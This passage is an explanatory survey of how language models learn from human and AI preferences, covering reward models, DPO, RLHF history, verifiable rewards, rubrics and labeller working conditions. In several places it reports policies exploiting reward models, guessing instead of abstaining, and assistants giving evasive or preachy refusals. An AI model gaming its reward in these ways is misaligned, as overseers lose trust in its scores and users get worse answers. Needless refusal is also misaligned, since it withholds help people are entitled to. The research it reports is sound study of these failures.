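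If all 100 chose the question, the loss would keep falling however far apart the scores moved. Christiano and colleagues limited this by penalising large weights in the network. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Without that assumption, a gap of 5 gives the worse clip a 0.7 percent chance of being chosen, so a judge who presses the wrong key produces a loss of 5.0 and a large update in the wrong direction. With it, the chance never falls below 5 percent, and the same mistake produces a loss of 2.9.

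Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the answers exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Developers usually shift the scores to average zero.

### Keeping the policy near a reference model

With a reward model in hand, a developer could train the assistant to get the highest score it can. But the reward model is only accurate for replies similar to those that people compared, and a policy that chases its scores will tend to find replies that it overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation. The policy may also end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore freeze a copy of the language model as it was before this stage, the reference model, and train the policy to maximise

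average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over replies the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the two models are identical, the divergence is 0. The number β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

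Suppose the reference model outputs "yes, that's fine" with probability 0.8 and a question about the tablets with probability 0.2. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so the first reply can have a reward of 0 and the question a reward of 1. Let β be 0.5.

| Policy | Quick yes | Question | Average reward | β × divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
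| Always asks | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Best mixture | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Always giving the better reply scores no higher than not training at all, because the penalty uses up the gain. The best mixture comes from a formula:

best probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quick yes gets 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, and the question gets 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48. Their sum, Z, is 2.28, and dividing each value by Z gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

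*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that this is the optimum. For any policy, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the policy's divergence from the one the formula gives. Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the formula and the divergence is zero. That maximum is β ln Z, here 0.5 × ln 2.28 = 0.41, the total in the last row of the table.

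*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model serves as the prior belief, and the reward as evidence. In the example, the prior favours the quick yes by 4 to 1, while the evidence favours the question by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1.

A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. The question's probability is 0.40 with β at 1, 0.93 at 0.25, and 0.9998 at 0.1. This is desirable only if the reward model is right. Suppose the reference model would also produce a certain garbled reply about once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 2. The best policy produces that reply about 2 percent of the time with β at 0.5, and 99 percent of the time with β at 0.1.

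Nobody can apply the formula directly to a real assistant, because calculating Z would mean scoring every reply the assistant could write. Developers have instead used reinforcement learning to approach the optimum, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores them, the program subtracts each reply's penalty from its score, and the algorithm makes replies with high totals more likely.

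### Training on the comparisons directly

A system can learn from preferences without turning them into a reward. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts earlier methods into three groups: those that learn a numerical score, those that learn to predict which of two options a person would prefer, and those that adjust the policy directly. For language models, Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly and in theory has the same optimum as training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

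The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = β × ln(best probability ÷ reference probability) + β ln Z

So if somebody hands over the best policy, its probabilities reveal the rewards that it is best for, apart from the unknown β ln Z. But that term is the same for every reply to a given question, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. When one reward is subtracted from the other, β ln Z disappears. What's left is a prediction of people's choices that contains no reward model, only the policy and the reference model:

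P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))), where s = β × ln(policy probability ÷ reference probability)

A developer can now use the same loss, −ln of the probability given to the labeller's choice, to adjust the policy instead of a reward model.

In the ibuprofen example, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both values of s are 0, the prediction is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. Suppose 73 percent of labellers prefer the question. Training raises the question's probability from 0.2 to 0.65 and lowers that of the quick yes from 0.8 to 0.35. This is the same mixture as before, reached without computing a reward. The values of s are now 0.5 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.2) = 0.59 and 0.5 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.8) = −0.41, and the gap of 1 between them gives a prediction of 73 percent, which matches the labellers.

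With DPO, the developer doesn't have to train a separate reward model, have the policy write new replies during training, or tune a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with up to six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. OpenAI's GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. For dialogue, the comparison with PPO was inconclusive because the researchers couldn't get the one PPO-trained model they tested to do better than a base language model with no training on preferences.

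A developer who uses DPO gives up training on fresh samples. A reward model can score a reply that no person has seen, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can also test the reward model separately from the policy. DPO's loss depends only on the replies in the pairs it is given. A policy could give the question and the quick yes a tenth of their best probabilities, 0.065 and 0.035, and give the other 90 percent to a reply that nobody compared. Its loss would be exactly the same as the best policy's. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs a similar case with three possible answers, in which DPO can reach its lowest loss with a policy that gives the third answer 90 percent of the time, although the reference model never gives it. PPO would not do this, because its penalty for an answer with a reference probability of zero is infinite.

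This case is extreme, because real language models don't give any text a probability of exactly zero, but it shows why DPO's equivalence to reinforcement learning depends on comparisons that cover the replies the policy might come to write. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out more generally that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher average reward, though it also says that DPO training is less noisy and can use replies from any source.

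Later work has mostly favoured fresh samples. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) studies training on fixed comparisons, but acknowledges recent findings that methods using samples from the current policy often do better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. It proves a lower limit on the data needed by any method that samples only from the starting policy, and finds an exponential gap in overhead between these methods and those that keep sampling from the current policy. This result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show how large the difference will be for a particular assistant.

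One compromise is online DPO. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the current policy writes several replies to each question, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair for the DPO loss. The program then repeats this with the updated policy. The training step stays simple, but the developer needs a reward model again. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that such methods are still limited by what the policy produces, so if the assistant never asks about the tablets, no pair will contain that question.

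Plain DPO remains useful when fresh attempts are expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that carries out long research tasks. Its developers trained it with about 21,000 pairs of earlier attempts to avoid the cost of new research throughout training.

### What the mathematics assumes about people

Reward models and DPO both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every option has a place on a single scale. Suppose a labeller prefers reply A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is kinder. No three scores can reproduce those choices. Wirth and colleagues note that when criteria conflict, two options may not be comparable, yet many methods assume that one must be better.

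The basic model also assumes that people often make mistakes when the options are close and almost never when they are far apart. It uses one set of scores for everyone, although labellers disagree. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods that learn from preferences, warns that conclusions drawn from people's choices may be poor if the type and degree of their biases are unknown.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it, so a better clip is one in which better things happen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead pay attention to the quality of the decisions. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car that escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. A sum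 of rewards favours the first clip because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues propose that people choose the clip with less regret, meaning the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, this is

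regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. Suppose an agent in a corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. The starting position is worth −5. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model gives each clip a 50 percent chance of being preferred. But the first clip ends in a position worth −3 and the second in one worth −7. Subtracting each clip's total reward and final value from the starting value gives regrets of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting that gap of 4 into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98 percent chance that a person prefers the first clip.

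The regret model can also recover information from preferences that a model based on summed reward can't. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10, and the safe option earns 0. The gamble is worth taking on average if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. A person who always prefers the clip with the better outcome will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in either case, so we can't tell from their choices whether the prize is 11 or 9. A person who judges the decision will prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe clip to both gambling clips if it is 9.

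To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with every reward and penalty given in dollars. After excluding workers who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss in predicting these choices was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The summed-reward model gave the typical choice a probability of about 54 percent and the regret model about 57 percent, both modest improvements on the 50 percent from guessing. Agents trained on the regret model made near-optimal deliveries more often when there were few comparisons, but with enough comparisons both models produced near-optimal agents.

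The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true when the judges lack expertise. A labeller who knows nothing about drug interactions can't tell that the quick yes was a bad decision, and may see only a friendly answer.

How people compare two outputs also depends on the instructions they are given. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, to consider only what they saw, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. Those instructions steer people towards the summed-reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested such steering by showing people the quantities they would compare under a given model, training them to follow the model, or changing the question. Changing the question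 had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

The same study notes that the dispute often matters less for language models, because most training treats a whole reply as a single decision. If the task ends with the reply, the reply's regret is the best possible reward minus its own reward, so the gap between two replies is the same under both models. But the question about tablets gives the user no advice yet, so a labeller who prefers it to the quick yes is already judging a decision, and the score includes their forecast of how the conversation will go.

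*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions and a developer treats the learned numbers as rewards to add up. In the corridor, a step forward has a regret of 0 and a step back has a regret of 2, so the correct scores are 0 and −2. Comparisons between clips of equal length determine only the gap of 2, so scores of +1.5 and −0.5 fit them equally well. With the second set, each step forward and back gains a point, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will pace the corridor again.

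## How did human feedback shape language models, and what does it do in them now?

Two years after people taught a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing video clips, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same approach on text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers read a passage from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the happiest or, in a separate task, the most vivid. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for vividness.

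### Labellers who rewarded copying

Summaries went less well. The researchers collected 60,000 labels and trained the model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, but it learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 percent of the time for the posts and 98 percent for the articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons for the posts and 84 percent for the articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

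The instructions told labellers to penalise errors and repetition but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred the copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because that check was quick. They didn't catch this during the project, partly because labels went into training as they arrived, which made quality control harder.

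In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and a different way of working with labellers. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches. They also wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often labellers agreed with them. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The labellers stood in for the researchers, who had defined a good summary by their own judgement but didn't have time to make 64,832 comparisons themselves.

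This time the model did more than copy. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on feedback, to the original posters' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on examples, the figure was 43 percent. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, which accounts for some of their advantage. Corrected for length, the figure for the largest of them, with 6.7 billion parameters, was still about 65 percent.

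### From summaries to assistants

OpenAI's customers asked its models for stories, ideas, rewrites and answers as well as summaries. GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, had learned to continue text from the internet and often failed to do what they asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three stages. They called the result InstructGPT.

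First, the contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the models' replies from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because a contractor who reads one prompt and ranks nine replies produces 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. The last stage needed no new human labels. In it, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with the first stage's model as the reference model.

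Labellers preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to replies from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 41 percent. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

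Human input also included the researchers' choices about what to ask for. During training, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims, but in the final evaluation they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to "human values" in general.

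The AI company Anthropic trained its assistant on conversations with crowdworkers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so that the reward model could learn to score such replies low. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. For about five weeks, they also retrained their models roughly weekly and had workers chat with the new versions, which improved both the models and the data.

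The two aims conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Mixing the data helped, but the assistant still often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers later traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Fixing this with more human feedback would have required new instructions and another round of labelling.

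### AI judgements guided by written principles

The company tried a cheaper method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). It replaced the human labels about harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles that the researchers called a constitution.

The method has two stages. The first starts with a model trained only to be helpful. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model might recommend an app. A program then prompts the model to criticise its reply according to one of the principles and rewrite it. The new reply might explain that getting in would invade the neighbour's privacy. The program repeats this with other principles, and the researchers train a fresh model on the rewritten replies.

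In the second stage, that model writes two replies to each harmful request. Another model is given both replies and a principle, such as choosing the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It must answer A or B, and the probabilities it assigns to those answers become the label, so if it gives A a probability of 0.7, the reward model learns to predict 0.7 for A. From here the training is the same as RLHF. The researchers used AI comparisons only for harm, mixing 182,831 of them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

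In tests with crowdworkers, the new assistant was less harmful than the one trained on human labels at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the human labels. The researchers told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a reply that explained its objection to an equally harmless one that dodged the question, and the workers who produced the older labels hadn't received that instruction. So some of the improvement probably came from the researchers having a better idea of what a good refusal looks like, rather than from AI labels being more accurate. The practical advantage of a constitution is that they could act on this idea by editing a sentence. They also rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction when too much training produced preachy replies with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

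In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more directly. They trained one set of models on human comparisons and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, a Google language model. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a model trained only on examples 71 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the human-feedback model. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. For dialogue about harmful topics, people rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's replies as harmless, against 76 percent of the human-feedback model's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

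These results make a good case for AI labels on fairly simple tasks. However, the researchers chose PaLM 2's instructions by testing which wording agreed best with several thousand existing human comparisons. They also had it judge each pair in both orders, because the order affected its choice. Without human judgements, they couldn't have found the best instructions or known that the method had worked.

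The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the substitution as replacing the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers reply A with the probability that an AI judge does. Any bias in the AI judge's preferences passes into training. If the judge favors long answers more than people do, collecting a million of its labels will only estimate the wrong preference more precisely. The review describes newer methods that correct for this by combining many AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

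### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need to ask for anyone's preference, because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the same as in RLHF, but the checking program replaces the reward model. Tulu 3's developers added this step after ordinary preference training.

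The Chinese company DeepSeek then left preference training out of an experimental model, R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model was rewarded for correct answers, which a program could check by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. It was also rewarded for following a format that placed the reasoning and the answer each between their own markers.

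For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each one's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, so that only the reward for correctness differs. That reward has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

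Programs scored about 5.3 million answers during training, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It also began to write longer reasoning in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found that policies learn to exploit them during long training. With 5.3 million attempts, a policy has many chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes. This is a strong argument for using a checker where one exists. Checkers can have mistakes too, for example if a set of tests misses a bug, but a developer who finds such a mistake can fix the checker without collecting new judgements.

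### Scoring rubrics

Most requests don't have an answer that a program can check. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubrics as an extension of AI feedback. Developers first used AI judges to replace preference labels, then to evaluate models, and more recently to score replies against rubrics.

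In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric itself from a question and a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. The model's prompt suggests making brevity an optional criterion where it matters.

Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question has three criteria, and a reply's score is the share of the total weight that it earns.

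| Criterion | Weight | "Yes, that's fine" | A short question about the tablets | A long leaflet that ends with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which tablets the user takes | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Is brief | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Unlike a single preference label, the rubric lists reasons, so a pharmacist could object to one of them. The leaflet scores higher here because a person or a model gave brevity a weight of 1. With a weight of 5, the short question would score 0.77 and the leaflet 0.62.

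Something similar happens in real training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a model trained on rubrics for research questions. Its answers became more complete, and their coverage score rose from 51.8 to 62.9. One AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred them to the untrained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet at most 1 percent of the answers this judge preferred passed a redundancy test, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the untrained model. Another AI judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra completeness as outweighing the extra length.

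A bad rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In *C2* (2026), a judge built on the language model Qwen3 identified the preferred reply 61 percent of the time without a rubric, 74.7 percent with a good one, and 49.3 percent, about chance, with a poor one. The effect is this large partly because GPT-5 had graded the rubrics on, among other things, how well they separated the preferred reply from the rejected one. Still, the result shows that AI judges follow the criteria they are given, including misleading ones.

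One remedy is to test the rubrics against people's choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model receives a reward when its rubric scores a report people preferred higher than one they rejected. It also receives rewards for format and for quality as rated by an AI judge, but only the human comparisons directly reflect what readers want from a report.

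Rubrics can also supplement a checker. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct number reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes using rubrics to penalise false steps in mathematical reasoning that such a program would miss.

### Where people still come in

R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek's researchers therefore built a second model, R1, with a longer process. They began with several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. They kept this reward even though it slightly lowered the model's performance, because it made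 the reasoning more readable. Checking answers alone would not justify that choice, since a correct answer gets the same score whatever mix of languages the reasoning uses.

For general helpfulness, the researchers returned to a reward model, trained on 66,000 comparisons. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, made all of these comparisons, judging each pair four times with the replies in random order. The researchers used their own judgement to set the rules for using the results. They kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour length. They used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using it for more steps could lead to reward hacking. They trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe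 according to written guidelines.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes one company's choices in January 2025, and other developers may rely more on human labels. But research from 2026 suggests a similar change, in which people make fewer quick comparisons and experts do more work on the standards that automated judges apply.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge legal answers. Annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric for what a sound answer must contain. Fixed rules or an AI judge then score candidate answers to form preference pairs, and an annotator checks each pair against the rubric. The researchers keep a pair only if the annotator agrees with the automatic preference. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes cases where the annotator would have correctly overruled the automatic scoring, which may be the most useful for finding a judge's weaknesses.

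*OSReward* (2026) tests automated graders for agents that operate a computer. Six graduate students in computer science first tried out the applications, then replayed the agents' attempts step by step, gave a verdict on each attempt and wrote down their reasons. Three people judged every attempt independently, and more experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours, which is a lot of time per label, but developers can use the verdicts to check a grader before it scores far more attempts than people could watch.

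People also test finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, thanks testers for their suggestions and feedback on what the models can do. Some research projects use very little feedback of this kind. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubrics, overall scores and code checks into one reward, and limits its human evaluation to a small check by three ordinary users. According to the paper, stronger conclusions about human preferences would need a larger evaluation with experts.

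### Is human feedback becoming unnecessary?

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, claims that checkable rewards eliminate both the subjectivity of RLHF and the cost of collecting its data. The claim about cost is largely right for tasks like competition mathematics. R1-Zero's reward contained no human comparisons, though somebody still had to supply problems with known answers and tests for the code.

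The claim about subjectivity is weaker. Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10 percent chance of guessing right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Both rules are automatic, but people have to choose between them by judging how much harm a wrong answer does to the person who relies on it.

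*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists less willingness to abstain among the side effects of this kind of training, along with poorly calibrated confidence and a tendency to drift from instructions. It still describes the method as effective where answers can be checked. Some developers now add a separate reward for well-judged refusals.

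The number of labels that people provide is therefore a poor measure of their influence on what a model learns.

| System | People's judgements of individual outputs | Some decisions by people about what to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries by Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 labels | Penalise errors and repetition, with no mention of copying |
| InstructGPT | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Put helpfulness first |
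| Anthropic's constitutional assistant | 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, none on harm | 16 principles about harm |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None in the reward | Which problems to use, what counts as correct, and the format |

Human labels disappear further down the table, but people still make decisions about the training, and a single decision can affect more of it. Each of Anthropic's principles guided about 11,400 comparisons on average. In R1-Zero, the rule for what counts as correct affected all 5.3 million scores. Bai and colleagues said that they chose the Anthropic principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should develop future ones.

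They also argued that a short list of principles is more transparent than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read and summarise. This seems right, since anyone can object to a written principle. But they acknowledged that automating judgements could obscure how decisions are made. Nobody can tell from a principle alone how an AI judge will apply it to a particular pair of replies, so somebody has to check a sample of its verdicts.

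Outside mathematics and code, the best evidence for replacing human judges with automated ones comes from experiments like the one by Lee and colleagues, in which people judged whether the replacement had worked. Developers probably need far fewer routine human comparisons than InstructGPT's contractors made, but they still need human judgements where automated judges disagree. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna differ on whether a more complete answer is worth its extra length, and more labels from either model won't show which is closer to what readers want.

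## Who gives the judgements, and how far do they agree?

The judgements behind a widely used model can come from very few people. About 40 contractors did the labelling for InstructGPT. Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harm has 169,352 comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 115 people made them, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The dataset doesn't record who made which choice, so nobody can check whether those people had similar tastes.

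### Crowdworkers, contractors and experts

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowdworkers, people who find short tasks on online marketplaces, to chat with language models and rate the replies. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good because they wanted people's own views.

Trained contractors stay longer and follow written instructions. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors with a test that measured, among other things, how often they ranked replies the way the researchers did. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Such contractors often work for an intermediary. According to Tech Policy Press, for example, the outsourcing firm Sama employs its workers, while Scale AI's platform Outlier hires independent contractors and pays them by the task.

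More recently, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals' judgement. Mercor, an American company that began as a recruitment platform in 2023, supplies doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, who write cases and problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct the model's answer. Most of the pay figures below come from Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that relies largely on Mercor's advertisements and its summary of data from job sites.

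| Group | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| PRISM's crowdworkers, 2023 | £9 |
| Simple AI-training tasks | $12–25 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 |
| Annotators for Zhang, Milli and colleagues | $28–90, depending on education and country |
| Lawyers on Mercor | $60–150 |
| Doctors on Mercor | $110–250 |

Workers may earn less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a company that offered Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

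凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor interviewed her through a program named Melvin, then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her whose model she was training. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it had been cancelled.

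Other reports describe similar insecurity. A worker in bianet's *Humans in the machine* said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when people ran over. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes a Mercor project for Meta that had about 5,000 labellers at its peak. When it ended early, Mercor offered them work on a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports from September 2025 that workers improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs at the contractor GlobalLogic after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose services for Meta include AI training, struck for union recognition and better wages.

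*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training and unclear standards for evaluating work, but also found that workers valued the flexibility. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the local minimum wage, makes its pay bands clear and offers mental-health support.

Hurried workers probably give worse judgements, because checking a long answer properly takes time, but these reports don't measure whether they do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue among the influences on labels and recommends regular audits and calibration tasks because labels can drift.

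### How often labellers agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. A separate group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77 percent of the time, so screening for like-minded people doesn't explain the agreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares highly trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. On 209 pairs of replies, the two groups gave the same verdict (better, worse or equal) 70 percent of the time. They chose opposite winners for only 4.5 percent of the pairs. In most of their disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other rated the replies equal.

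An agreement rate can't show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. If every pair has a better reply and each labeller picks it 84 percent of the time, two labellers will agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 percent, of the pairs. If instead nobody makes mistakes, but everyone agrees on only 46 percent of the pairs and tastes split evenly on the rest, two labellers will agree on 46 percent plus half of the other 54 percent, which is also 73 percent. A developer could reduce mistakes by hiring more careful labellers or averaging more votes, but neither would remove the difference in tastes.

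To find out what people actually disagree about, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several labellers per pair. Labellers had diverging preferences on about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, after the researchers left out cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these cases and recorded the causes. The most common ones were:

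| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

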